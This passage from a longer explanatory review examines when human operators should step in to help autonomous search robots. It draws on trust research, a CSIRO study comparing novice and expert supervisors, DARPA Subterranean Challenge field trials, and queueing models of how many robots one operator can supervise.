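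An emergency stop doesn't free the robot, but it gives the operator time to think without making the robot's situation worse. In the mud, every second of waiting before the stop made the later rescue harder.

Operators often step in even when no robot has stalled. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, recorded why expert operators intervened during field trials with CSIRO's robots. Some wanted to help a robot over difficult terrain, but others reassigned exploration points (the places a robot planned to visit next) so that the team would cover more ground. One operator explained that the robots would otherwise have had to work through all their exploration points before they might reach a priority area. Waiting does not solve this kind of problem, because the robots spend that time elsewhere.

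The same operators were comfortable leaving the robots alone when the team was doing well. They differed in how much control they liked to have, and they changed their behavior as information and constraints changed, so a single waiting time would fit them badly.

### Trust and self-confidence

Few operators have counted how often their robot recovers by itself, so they rely on how much they trust it. The most influential experiments on this kind of trust come from process control. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could leave three automatic controllers on or do the work by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

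In the first experiment, even a brief fault affected trust over several later trials. The second showed that trust alone was not enough to explain what people did. A statistical model that tracked trust and self-confidence over time, and included each person's general leaning toward manual or automatic control, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. The third experiment gave a similar result with different faults and linked those personal leanings to people's general attitudes to automation.

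Lee and Neville Moray concluded in 1994 that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to take manual control when their self-confidence is greater. Two operators who agree about how reliable a robot is may therefore respond differently when it stalls, because one is more confident in her own driving. Neither the trust nor the self-confidence has to be accurate, so an operator with great confidence and little skill tends to take over even from a robot that is doing better than she can.

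Trust also affects the first step of the decision. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so they check a robot that has recently failed more often and are less patient with it. In the model, low trust should raise both h and f. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, used a similar simulated plant and found that people based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if the fault had no effect on the overall result. Operators might therefore intervene more often with a search robot that visibly hesitates at every junction than with one that drives smoothly past an unsearched niche.

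FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat the Muir and Moray study, made in 2021 by a different Lee and colleagues. Muir and Moray had reported that trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. In the repeat, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The participants were students and, unlike the original operators, used automatic control more than manual control. The failure concerns how trust develops, so it doesn't refute the comparison between trust and self-confidence. It is still a reason not to apply numbers from one simulated plant to another group of operators, let alone to a mine.

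*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who controlled a remote robot switched modes when its reliability dropped and took longer to switch back after it improved. This delay fits Lee's result that a fault affects trust over several trials. It is partly reasonable, because a few minutes of good performance are weak evidence about a rare failure. But it means an operator can keep intervening at the old rate after an engineer has fixed the problem.

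*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes another experiment, in which operators chose between manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and their choices changed with the robot's reliability. The experiment measured trust by the time the robot spent in each mode, so it can't show that trust caused the choice of mode. The survey also describes a study in which reliability changed the outcome but had no measurable effect on pilots' reported trust. The trust people report can therefore differ from the trust inferred from how they use a robot.

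### An experiment with novices and experts

The most direct evidence on when people step in to help a search robot comes from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026), a study from CSIRO and Monash University. In the study, 27 staff and doctoral students supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored unknown tunnels. They used the software and operator interface that CSIRO had taken to the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The interface showed a growing 3D map, camera pictures and status messages. The researchers afterwards sorted the participants by reported experience into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators.

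Each person watched four scenarios. In the first, the robot met obstacles and got stuck in a narrow tunnel. In the second, it hesitated at an intersection, made a U-turn and got stuck at a dead end. In the third, it kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. In the fourth, it struggled with a slope and got stuck near an obstacle.

The robot's movements were prerecorded, so all participants saw the same events until they intervened. They could intervene only once per scenario, by setting a waypoint, which ended the scene. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have covered. Their baseline for timing was the moment when the robot had been stuck at the planned failure point for 10 seconds.

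| | Novices | Intermediates | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Earlier than both other groups | Later, closer to the failure point | Later, closer to the failure point |
| Waypoints | Often pointed the robot the wrong way | Often pointed the robot the wrong way | Similar to one another, and pointed away from the trouble |
| Coverage compared with the robot alone | No significant difference | Higher | Higher |
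| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

The novices' early interventions fit the waiting rule. The recordings included earlier delays that the robot recovered from by itself. The novices said they reacted to signs such as a robot that had stopped or come close to a wall, so they may have mistaken some of these delays for the real failure. More experienced participants waited longer. One intermediate waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot "sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time". With the invented numbers above, the chance that a stall is permanent rises from 54% to 76% over that interval. An experienced operator who had intervened in the second scenario thought afterwards that the system might have corrected itself if they had waited longer.

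Intervening well depended on choosing a good waypoint as well as on waiting. Most people in every group placed the waypoint near the robot, but a waypoint also sets the direction the robot should face. In the first scenario, novices and intermediates sent the robot into the narrow tunnel where it would have trouble, while experts turned it away from the failure point. The experts' robots covered the most ground in scenarios 1, 2 and 4. Some novices' interventions made the robot cover less ground than it would have alone. Intermediates timed their interventions much as the experts did, and they covered more ground than novices even though their waypoints were worse than the experts'.

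In scenario 3, the robot did better by itself than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end of the mission, when it chose the tunnel it had already explored. Only a few participants noticed and corrected that choice, and anyone who stepped in earlier interrupted a robot that was doing well. The scenario is a severe test for operators who feel they ought to do something, because there was nothing to correct for a long time and the eventual error was hard to see.

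The confidence ratings complicate Lee and Moray's rule because self-confidence alone can't explain when operators intervened. Novices felt about as confident as experts but intervened earlier. Intermediates felt much less confident than experts but intervened at about the same time. The experts may have trusted the robot more, which would fit the rule, but this is a guess because the published measures do not include trust in the robot.

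### How far the results hold

The study had only five experienced operators because the researchers could find no other suitable people. The group also mixed people who knew this simulator with people who had substantial experience in AI and robotics more generally. The novices were scientists and students at two research institutions, so firefighters or mine rescuers might behave differently.

Participants could intervene only once, which changes the decision about when to step in. In a real mission, an operator who sets a poor waypoint can set another ten seconds later, but in the study, a novice who reacted to a passing delay could do nothing about the failure that followed. This limit may partly explain the novices' poor coverage, and it may also have made the more experienced participants wait longer to intervene than they would underground.

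The statistical analysis wrongly treats the four intervention times from each participant as if they came from four different people. It compares the three groups using 96 degrees of freedom for error, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating random variation. That is the 108 times produced by the 27 participants, minus the 12 combinations of group and scenario. A mixed design, which the paper reports using, would compare the groups with 24 degrees of freedom, because there are 27 people in three groups.

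The difference matters if some people are consistently quick and others consistently slow. Let ρ be the correlation between the times of the same person in different scenarios. The test statistic F, which compares the differences between groups with random variation, then shrinks to roughly

F / (1 + 3ρ)

The published F for timing is 5.35, and with 24 degrees of freedom it needs to exceed about 3.40 to be significant at the 5% level. A modest correlation of 0.2 would reduce it to 3.34. The published F for the waypoints is 3.40, which is borderline even without any correlation. It is plausible that novices act earlier, and this agrees with their own explanations, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.006 suggests, and the evidence for a difference in waypoint positions is weaker still.

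The coverage results need even more caution. The degrees of freedom imply only four results for the robot alone, one per scenario, compared with 44 for the novices. With so few robot runs, the lack of a significant difference between novices and the robot doesn't show that novices were no help. Jiang and colleagues also report p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of intermediates and experts over novices and the robot, but the overall F for coverage is only 2.97. At that value, their test could not give any pair of groups a p-value much below 0.02. Several of the F values also don't match the sums of squares in their results table. These may be errors in reporting rather than in the data, but a reader can't tell without the data.

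Only 19 of the 27 participants rated their confidence. The published averages and spreads give an F statistic of about 9 for confidence, not the reported 23.29, although even 9 would be clearly significant. The low confidence of the intermediates is therefore probably real within this small group. The result does not establish that novices in general are as confident as experts.

Repeating the study with more experts, allowing several interventions and analysing the results by participant would settle most of these doubts. The repeat should also include long periods without failures. All four scenarios contain a failure, so they can't show how often novices would interrupt a robot that needs no help.

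### Predicting an intervention

Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots could estimate an operator's expertise from her behavior during the mission and adjust how much they do on their own. They cite Lewis and colleagues (2013), who grouped operators by measures such as how quickly they finished a task and how often they sent commands while steering. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help.

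Command counts are a limited measure of supervision because a good operator may send no commands for twenty minutes. Her gaze provides more data. Zhou (2026), in *Attune*, describes a tool published in August that records where an operator looks while she watches several robots. She then replays the recording and explains why her gaze moved from one robot to another. The software helps label further shifts and looks for patterns, which she can confirm or reject. The patterns varied, and Zhou wants to use them to design robot behavior that attracts or releases an operator's attention. The tool's output is a summary of gaze patterns, and how to forecast an intervention from it remains an open question.

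Gaze data could clarify why the intervention log shows no response to a stalled robot. An operator who looked at the robot for fifteen seconds and did nothing probably decided to wait, while one who never looked probably missed the stall. With this information, the robot could keep trying in the first case and signal for attention in the second. But a look doesn't prove that the operator understood what she saw, as scenario 3 illustrates.

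Lee's model shows how much trust and self-confidence can explain, but it relied on repeated ratings and a personal bias for each operator. A robot has neither when a stranger takes over the controls. The 2021 paper on mixed-initiative robots also cites models that predict an operator's trust in a swarm of robots, which might reduce the need for ratings. Any such model would still have to predict separately whether the operator will intervene and whether the robot needs it. A robot that learned only from the novices in the tunnel experiment would learn to expect help too early, and if it then stopped to wait for that help, it would prolong delays it could have overcome.

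## What operator input changed in field trials

In one of the four scenes of CSIRO's simulated tunnel, the robot did better alone than with help from anyone. CSIRO's field team had already studied how much its operators contributed to a search with real robots, using the system it built for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge.

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Subterranean Challenge over three years and held the final in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. Teams sent robots into courses the teams had never seen to look for artifacts, such as backpacks, drills, phones, gas leaks and warm mannequins that stood for survivors. Teams scored one point for each artifact they reported with the correct type and a position accurate to within five metres. The final had 40 hidden artifacts and lasted 60 minutes. Once the robots had entered the course, only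 one person per team, the Human Supervisor, could communicate with them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that DARPA intended this rule to minimise human intervention. CERBERUS and CSIRO's team shared the top score of 23, and CERBERUS won on the tie-break.

### Four hours in caves

DARPA cancelled the cave round because of the pandemic, so CSIRO's team staged its own in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes the team's fleet of drones, tracked vehicles and legged robots. The robots carried the same kind of sensors and shared maps, which helped each one keep working when it lost contact with the operator. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* analyses the logs of four 60-minute runs in these caves.

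The operator teleoperated robots for 8.65 minutes, or 3.6% of the four hours. The team correctly reported 16 of 44 artifacts. Ground robots detected 14 of these, and the operator identified the other two by inspecting the map. Robinson and colleagues credit two additional detections to the operator redirecting robots to new areas. Each of the four runs still ended with four points, including those in which redirection had helped. Nobody repeated the runs without an operator, so it is unknown whether the robots would eventually have reached those two artifacts by themselves. The low teleoperation time suggested that the robots might manage without help, and the team designed a second experiment to test this.

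### Twelve missions, half of them without help

The second experiment took place over three days at CSIRO's site in Brisbane, with a new course containing 16 artifacts each day. Each mission lasted 30 minutes, and most used three robots, two tracked and one four-legged. The two expert operators each had about 100 hours of experience. On every course, each operator first ran an assisted mission, in which he could set waypoints, reassign areas and tasks, or teleoperate the robots. He then ran an unassisted mission, in which he could only start the robots and confirm their detections. Safety observers followed the robots in both conditions and could press an emergency stop.

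The assisted teams found 90 of 96 artifacts, compared with a reported 81 for the unassisted teams. The assisted robots covered 17,714 square metres, compared with 15,937, and made their first detection after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds. The counts below come from the mission tables, which list when a robot flagged each artifact and when the operator opened the detection. Each cell gives the assisted mission first.

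| Missions | Found by the end | Flagged by minute 15 | Opened by the operator by minute 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 / 15 | 13 / 10 | 11 / 9 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 / 13 | 12 / 13 | 10 / 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 / 7 | 8 / 6 | 7 / 6 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 / 14 | 9 / 7 | 5 / 7 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 / 14 | 8 / 6 | 7 / 6 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 / 16 | 7 / 7 | 6 / 6 |
| All | 90 / 79 | 57 / 49 | 46 / 47 |

The unassisted total is 79, not 81. The difference appears to come from two artifacts in Mission 8 that the operator confirmed after the 30 minutes had ended. A robot had flagged one of them, a rope, with 31 seconds left.

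Three of the six pairs tied, and the assisted team found more in the other three. If help made no difference, all three of those pairs would favor the assisted team one time in eight, so the count of pairs alone is weak evidence. Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 extra finds. Without those missions, the totals are 76 out of 80 with help and 72 out of 80 without it.

In Mission 6, an added obstacle narrowed a passage, and the unassisted robots made little progress beyond it. An operator recalled that one robot got through but then generated no task that would have taken it further. He thought briefly teleoperating it past a chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. A minute of help might therefore have led to several more finds. But the unassisted robots found 14 artifacts on the same course in Mission 8, so they did not always get stuck there. Robinson and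 colleagues describe coverage in the other pairs as similar by the end, so most of the difference in area covered probably also comes from Missions 5 and 6.

The average gain from an operator therefore depends heavily on how often a site has places that the robots can physically cross but their software can't handle. Outside Missions 5 and 6, the gain was less than one artifact per mission. The courses also left little room for a larger gain, because the robots found every artifact in three of the 12 missions. Redirecting a robot might matter more in a bigger mine or with less time.

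The two conditions differed in error correction as well as steering. Operators of unassisted missions could not correct the type or position of an object that a robot had reported wrongly, even if the picture made the mistake obvious. In Mission 1, an operator had to work out the positions of two objects himself, and he believed that at least one of those points would have been impossible without him. Some of the 11 extra finds may come from such corrections rather than better driving.

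The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, but the missions took place in 2022 or earlier. CSIRO's trial is still the more direct comparison because the newer field tests of the forest robots and WildOS counted interventions but did not run the same search with and without an operator.

### A lead lost in the review queue

Halfway through the missions, the assisted robots had flagged 57 of the eventual finds, compared with 49 for the unassisted ones. This lead was spread over several pairs and did not depend on Mission 6. But the operators had opened only 46 of those detections in the assisted missions and 47 in the unassisted ones, so the lead had not resulted in operators seeing more of the finds by that point.

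The same happened with the mannequins, the finds that would matter most in a real search. Assisted robots flagged the mannequin almost a minute earlier on average, at 3:12 compared with 4:07, but operators opened that detection later, at 6:13 compared with 5:56 in the unassisted missions. In Mission 1, a robot flagged the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't open the picture until 10:58 or report the find until 13:50. In the unassisted mission that followed, the robot took more than four minutes to flag the same mannequin, but the operator reported it at 7:44.

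Across all artifacts, assisted operators took an average of 1:43 minutes to open a detection and another 1:41 to report it. Unassisted operators took 1:08 to open one and 0:31 to report it.

Divided attention is a plausible cause, but so is the order of the missions. The assisted mission always came first, so by the second the operator had already seen pictures of most of the artifacts and knew where they were. He also had no corrections to make. The team had never asked its operators to report quickly, so they may have postponed reviews they could have done at once. Reversing the order for half the pairs would have removed much of this doubt.

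The operators rated the assisted missions significantly higher for mental, physical and time demands and for effort, but did not rate their own performance significantly differently. These ratings come from only two people, one of whom said that stress from helping to set up the experiments carried over into his runs.

### Emergency stops and teleoperation time

Robinson and colleagues also claim a safety benefit, based on two emergency stops in the assisted missions and three in the unassisted ones. In the assisted missions, an observer stopped a robot that was trying to climb a steep ramp, and another robot fell into a ditch. In the unassisted missions, one robot caught on equipment, one fell over and one pulled on a temporary fence. The fall counted as a stop although nobody pressed the button.

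The paper reports these events as one stop per 563 minutes of robot time with help and one per 371 minutes without, a reduction of 34%. Five stops are too few to support that figure, because if both conditions were equally dangerous, the assisted runs would have two or fewer of the five half the time. A 95% confidence interval for the change in the stop rate runs from a reduction of about 94% to a nearly sixfold increase. The reported times between stops also look about twice as long as they should be. Each condition had 19 robot runs of 30 minutes, or 570 minutes in all, so two stops make one per 285 minutes.

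The figures for teleoperation also disagree, though all of them show that it took up a small part of the work. Operators steered by hand for an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per assisted mission. The paper reports this as 7.6% of mission time, but it is 6.8% of half an hour. Elsewhere, the paper reports teleoperation as 1.25%. Dividing by the combined time of all the robots instead of the operator's time gives about 2%, which matches neither reported percentage.

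The robots spent 70% of the mission time in directed autonomy and 12% in full autonomy. In directed autonomy, a robot can work for a long time on one task or priority area that the operator has set, so the 70% doesn't mean that the operator was giving commands for 21 minutes out of 30.

### Why the operators stepped in

Besides helping with difficult terrain and reassigning exploration points, the operators often stepped in to save time. The software limits a robot's speed according to how far it is from its planned path, and planning takes time. An operator with a good radio link can bypass the speed limit and the planning and drive at full speed. One operator took over late in Mission 7 because a legged robot had fallen and a tracked one was making too little progress in the time left. When asked why he switched to teleoperation, he mentioned panic and knowing that there were still artifacts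 to find.

He also called teleoperation a last resort, because an operator using a joystick can't do anything else. If two robots had needed steering at once, he would have had to choose one. He preferred cases where ten seconds of help would let a robot continue by itself. At one tight doorway, he let the robot try several times before he stepped in.

Some reasons for intervening had little to do with what the robots were doing. One operator, in a bad mood after trouble with the robots, felt more inclined to intervene, though he wasn't sure whether his mood or the harder course was the cause. Such a mood could change the intervention rate even if the robots' error rate stayed the same.

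Missing information also delayed help that the robots did need. One operator said he had no direct way to know about a motor fault and noticed it only when he eventually checked that robot and saw it hadn't moved.

After watching the unassisted missions, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less in future. In Mission 8, one operator expected the robots' choice of route to leave too little time to cover the course, but the robots covered it. In Mission 12, the unassisted robots flagged all 16 artifacts by 25:34, nearly four minutes before the assisted robots of Mission 11 flagged their last. The operators recommended that newcomers watch the robots work alone before taking control. But the first pair of missions might have led newcomers to intervene more, because the assisted robots flagged their fifteenth artifact almost nine minutes before the unassisted robots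 did.

An older study with real robots, *I call shotgun!*, supports the operators' conclusion. More than 100 novices did a search and detection task with a robot. They did better when the robot drove with their support than when they drove with the robot's support, and best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

Part of the operators' new confidence may have come from the safety observers. One operator said he didn't concentrate much on the robots' safety because he knew other people were watching them, and that he might have felt more stress if he had been responsible for stopping them. In a collapsed mine, no observer walks behind the robot, so a team that adopts a hands-off style from these trials would be using it without that safeguard.

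### When taking over caused damage

One operator described an earlier cave run, outside the experiment, in which he and his colleagues lost confidence in the robots' software and took manual control. They made the robots roll over and damaged the hardware. He concluded that operators should trust the autonomy, which had improved a good deal since they began working with it.

This is a recollection that no log supports. It doesn't show how often operators cause such accidents, or what the robots would have done if left alone. But it is a clear example of an intervention that caused an error. It also happened to specialists, so inexperience alone can't explain it.

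Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work on disaster robots, including a book by Robin Murphy, for the claim that operators contribute to more than half of robot failures. This share leaves out the failures operators prevent, so it can't show whether they do more harm than good. In Mission 2, for example, an operator watched a legged robot walk into a grassy area and later fall. He would have moved it away if the rules had allowed it, which he thought might have prevented the fall.

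An intervention can also fail without breaking anything. In Mission 5, an operator decided that a robot was taking too long to reach its waypoint, so he took the controls and drove it into a side branch as fast as he could. He failed to explore the whole section, and he suspected that the two missing artifacts were there. The robot might have done no better alone, but the attempt took attention he could have given to the other robots or the review queue.

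### Other supervisors in the challenge

Team MARBLE from the University of Colorado Boulder came third in the final with 18 artifacts. *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* (Biggie and Heckman, 2022) lists five interventions by the team's supervisor, not counting the launches. Together they lasted 18 minutes, which is 30% of the supervisor's hour but 7.5% of four robot-hours.

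Two of these interventions account for 14 of the 18 minutes. Both opened up new parts of the course, and map coverage rose after each. Three minutes into the run, the supervisor drove a legged robot through a narrow cave passage. The planner had found no route into it because the team had set a large safety distance around the robot before the mission, but the supervisor could guess from the map that more cave lay beyond. At 22 minutes, the supervisor drove another robot through fog for ten minutes. The planner could find a route there but gave it a low priority because it estimated that the route would add little to the map. The risk was acceptable because that robot had few other places left to explore, and three more robots would have carried on if it had got lost.

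Biggie and Heckman compare this run with an unsupervised one, which covered a similar area in the urban section but much less of the tunnel and cave. The unsupervised run took place in a simulator, however, so the supervisor was not the only difference. The planner's settings are better evidence of the supervisor's effect. They would probably have kept the robot out of the narrow passage however long it ran, and the fog would have stayed a low priority until the robot ran out of better options.

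The other three interventions achieved less. In one, the supervisor spent 200 seconds trying to get a robot down a staircase and failed. In the other two, which each took less than 25 seconds, the supervisor turned robots away from the course exit because the team had made the forbidden zone around it too small.

Team MARBLE's longer account, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), states that planner failures never led anyone to teleoperate a robot. This can be true of the same events, since the planner did what its settings required, but leaving the cave passage unexplored would still have been an autonomy error. A team that records only software faults will find fewer reasons for human help than one that also records areas the robots missed.

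The supervisor also raised MARBLE's score by correcting and adding artifact reports. Of the team's 18 artifacts, 11 came from robot reports that the supervisor passed on unchanged. Two more scored only after the supervisor corrected their positions, and the supervisor found the other five in camera pictures where the software had reported nothing. Under the rules of CSIRO's unassisted missions, which allowed no corrections, MARBLE would have scored 11 with the same robot routes. The team added the live pictures during the final event, after noticing that it had spare bandwidth. CU Boulder (2021) quotes Humbert, the team's leader, as crediting additional human-robot interaction with five to seven more points, which fits these figures. According to *CERBERUS* (2022), the CERBERUS team had also given its supervisor compressed image streams for reporting artifacts by hand in the earlier rounds.

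MARBLE's supervisor missed three more artifacts despite receiving information about them, which the team blames on the high workload. The scoring times suggest that some of that workload came from the ten minutes of driving through fog. The team scored only one artifact between 17:23 and 35:51, a period that includes the drive, and then scored five in three minutes. Some reports may have been waiting while the supervisor drove, as in CSIRO's assisted missions, or the robots may have reached an area with more artifacts after the fog.

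Other teams tried to reduce the load on their supervisors. CERBERUS's supervisor had to switch between several computers in the early rounds but used a single one in the final. Team CoSTAR built a software assistant that schedules tasks for both the supervisor and the robots, and *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) lists not overwhelming the single supervisor among its aims. Team Explorer used human assistants to remind the operator of tasks that were due, so that the operator could concentrate on the robots, according to *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024).

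## One operator supervising many robots

While MARBLE's supervisor spent ten minutes driving one robot through fog, nobody was free to help the other three. More staff would solve that problem, but rescue services have reasons to keep teams small. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision* (Wong and Seet, 2017) cites a report that fire chiefs at the World Trade Center wanted as few people as possible in the disaster area after the attacks of September 2001. It also describes a series of experiments in which operators' workload rose with the number of robots. The number of robots one person can handle depends mainly on how long each robot works alone and how long it takes to help it.

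### From neglect time to fan-out

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to a robot to bring it back to acceptable performance, including the time spent working out what has happened, deciding what to do and entering the command.

Suppose that each robot explores for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. While the first robot explores, the operator can help six others in turn, and she returns to the first just as it needs her again. She can therefore keep seven robots going:

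Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120/20 + 1 = 7

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can keep working at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich devised the formula for calculating it. A planner that doubles the neglect time or a display that halves the interaction time would raise fan-out to 13.

The formula requires the robots to work independently. Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, cite an experiment in which steering just two robots to push a box together took up all of an operator's attention. The formula also requires the robots to ask for help in perfect rotation, which real robots don't do.

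### Robots that have to wait

If two robots get stuck at the same moment, one of them has to wait. Queueing theory can estimate how much work this costs. Treat the operator as a single server, and let the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages of 120 and 20 seconds (both with exponential distributions). With N robots and a = 20/120, the chance that no robot needs help is

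P₀ = 1 / [1 + N·a + N(N − 1)·a² + … + N!·aᴺ]

and the average number of robots at work is

Robots working = (120/20) × (1 − P₀)

Robots explore for an average of 120 seconds for every 20 seconds of help, so even an operator who never rests can't keep more than six robots exploring at once.

| Robots in the team | Working, on average | Share of time the operator is busy | Interventions per robot per hour | Average wait for help | Requests that wait over a minute |
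|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 53% | 24 | 11 s | 4% |
| 7 | 4.9 | 81% | 21 | 32 s | 19% |
| 10 | 5.7 | 96% | 17 | 69 s | 50% |
| 15 | 6.0 | almost 100% | 12 | 160 s | 93% |

Under the simple formula, one operator can supervise seven robots, but together they do the work of only 4.9. Adding an eleventh robot would increase the total by only about an eighth of one robot's work.

Long interactions do more damage than would be expected from the averages. If the operator in this example drove one robot for ten minutes, each of the others would have less than a 1% chance of still working at the end. MARBLE's robots evidently had much longer neglect times, since the drive through fog did not stop the whole team.

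### Fewer interventions, more unattended errors

In the table, interventions per robot fall by half between 4 and 15 robots because each robot spends more of the hour waiting, although the robots are no better. A team that added robots and then reported interventions per hour of deployment would seem to have improved its software. Dividing by hours of exploration removes this distortion. The rate is then 30 per hour however many robots there are, because a robot needs help after 120 seconds of work on average.

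If autonomy errors become impossible to repair after a minute, for example because a spinning track digs itself in, the operator reaches at most 96% of them in time with 4 robots, 81% with 7 and half with 10. In the five-probability model, r falls because the operator's correct commands arrive too late. The queue model also assumes that a robot in trouble stops and waits. The same delay does more harm if the robot keeps going, as the robot did at the curtain.

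### Time to notice and time to catch up

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting time to the fan-out formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 20 seconds, the operator in the example can supervise four robots instead of seven. This wait consists of time in the queue, time during the interaction itself, and delays because the operator has lost track of the robot's situation. In a simulation with several uncrewed aircraft, including these waits reduced predictions of how many one person could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the aircraft's situation. Predictions fell by 36% even when the aircraft acted by themselves unless the operator objected, an arrangement that should nearly eliminate the queue.

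Lost awareness can delay help because the operator is slow to notice that a robot has stopped or slow to work out its situation. In the queue model, if an operator of seven robots takes an average of 30 seconds to notice a stopped robot, the number at work falls from 4.9 to 4.3. If she notices at once but needs 10 extra seconds to work out each robot's situation, it falls to 3.7. The shorter delay does more harm because it keeps her busy while the other robots in the queue wait. An alarm can help her notice a stopped robot sooner, but only a display that explains the robot's situation can help her understand it faster.

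### What happened in the maze

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared fan-out formulas with what people achieved. Twelve volunteers supervised 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots in eight-minute sessions, using the same maze task as in the 2008 study. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, as a substitute for searching a camera picture.

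The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though they tended to fetch them from deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots. Crandall and Cummings put the actual fan-out at between four and six robots.

The simple formula's prediction of fan-out varied with the size of the team used to measure neglect time. With two robots, operators had time to spare and changed a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave erratically, which cut the neglect period short. With eight, they left each robot alone until it reached its goal. Interaction time differed by only 2.3 seconds between the smallest and largest teams. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the operator is, and a test with two robots will underestimate how long the same robots could work alone.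 The formula that included waiting times gave steadier predictions, but they were too low.

Operators also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew. Crandall and Cummings estimated this by simulating other choices and comparing the results. The robots in the maze always knew exactly where they were, so the figure of four to six robots doesn't apply to a mine, but the change in operators' behavior might.

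The later model by Crandall and Cummings, whose data showed the last-minute burst of rerouting in teams of eight, replaces the averages with four sets of recorded behavior:

- how a robot's state changes while the operator helps it
- how it changes while she attends to something else
- how long she takes to choose the next robot
- which robot she chooses

A program draws from these records at random and simulates the mission many times. It can then estimate how a faster interface or a more capable robot would change the score, provided the other three parts of the model stay the same.

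### When software advises the operator

That condition failed when Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tried to improve operators' choices in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*. They started from the puzzling result that only three of the 16 participants in an earlier study used fewer than eight robots, although operators with eight could have left two outside the maze and scored as well as with six.

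The researchers used the model to look for a better plan. Each plan ranked the kinds of robot that might need attention in each minute of the mission, such as robots without a task or robots ready to pick up an object. With 24 possible rankings per minute, there are about 110 billion possible plans for eight minutes. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best plans found so far. The model predicted that the chosen plan would raise the score by nearly three points and more than halve the number of lost robots.

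Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three modes. In manual mode, they chose each robot themselves. In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In automatic mode, it selected the next robot for them.

| | Manual | Guided | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the plan | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
| Interaction time | Shortest | About 0.6 s longer than manual | About 1.6 s longer than manual |
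| Participants' views | No clear preference | Favorite of 8 out of 12 | Least liked by 8 out of 12 |

The predicted gain did not appear. Average scores were lowest in the automatic mode, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.609). Participants took longer to understand a robot's situation when they had not chosen the robot themselves. In the queue example, an extra 1.6 seconds would lower the maximum number of working robots from 6 to about 5.6. The computer upgrade before the second study also made the model's predictions inaccurate, because it made the mouse wheel more sensitive and participants found cities in 15 seconds instead of 20.

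Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it. The scores alone don't support this, because they show no advantage for either approach. The analysis also treats 36 scores from 12 people as if they came from 36 people, which makes a consistent difference between modes harder to detect. The better arguments are that a small change in equipment impaired the model, and that operators who can ignore bad advice can limit the damage. Some participants also said the highlights helped them notice robots they would otherwise have missed. However, participants rated their workload lowest in the automatic mode, so a tired operator might reasonably prefer that mode if she could always override its choices.

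### Which robot to help first

As teams grow, it becomes impractical to compare every possible plan before advising the operator. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, use a shortcut from the theory of restless bandits. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the original problem is choosing which of several machines to play. The machines are restless if they keep changing while nobody plays them, as robots do while nobody attends to them.

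The method places a hypothetical charge on the operator's time. A robot's Whittle index, named after the mathematician Peter Whittle, is the charge at which helping the robot and leaving it alone are equally good. Helping is the better choice only when the charge is below the index. The software calculates each robot's index separately and sends help to the robot with the highest one. With three operators, it picks the top three.

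A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose a stuck robot stays stuck until someone helps it, and let v be the value of one second of its search. Over a long mission, the rent at which help just pays for itself is

Index = v × neglect time / interaction time

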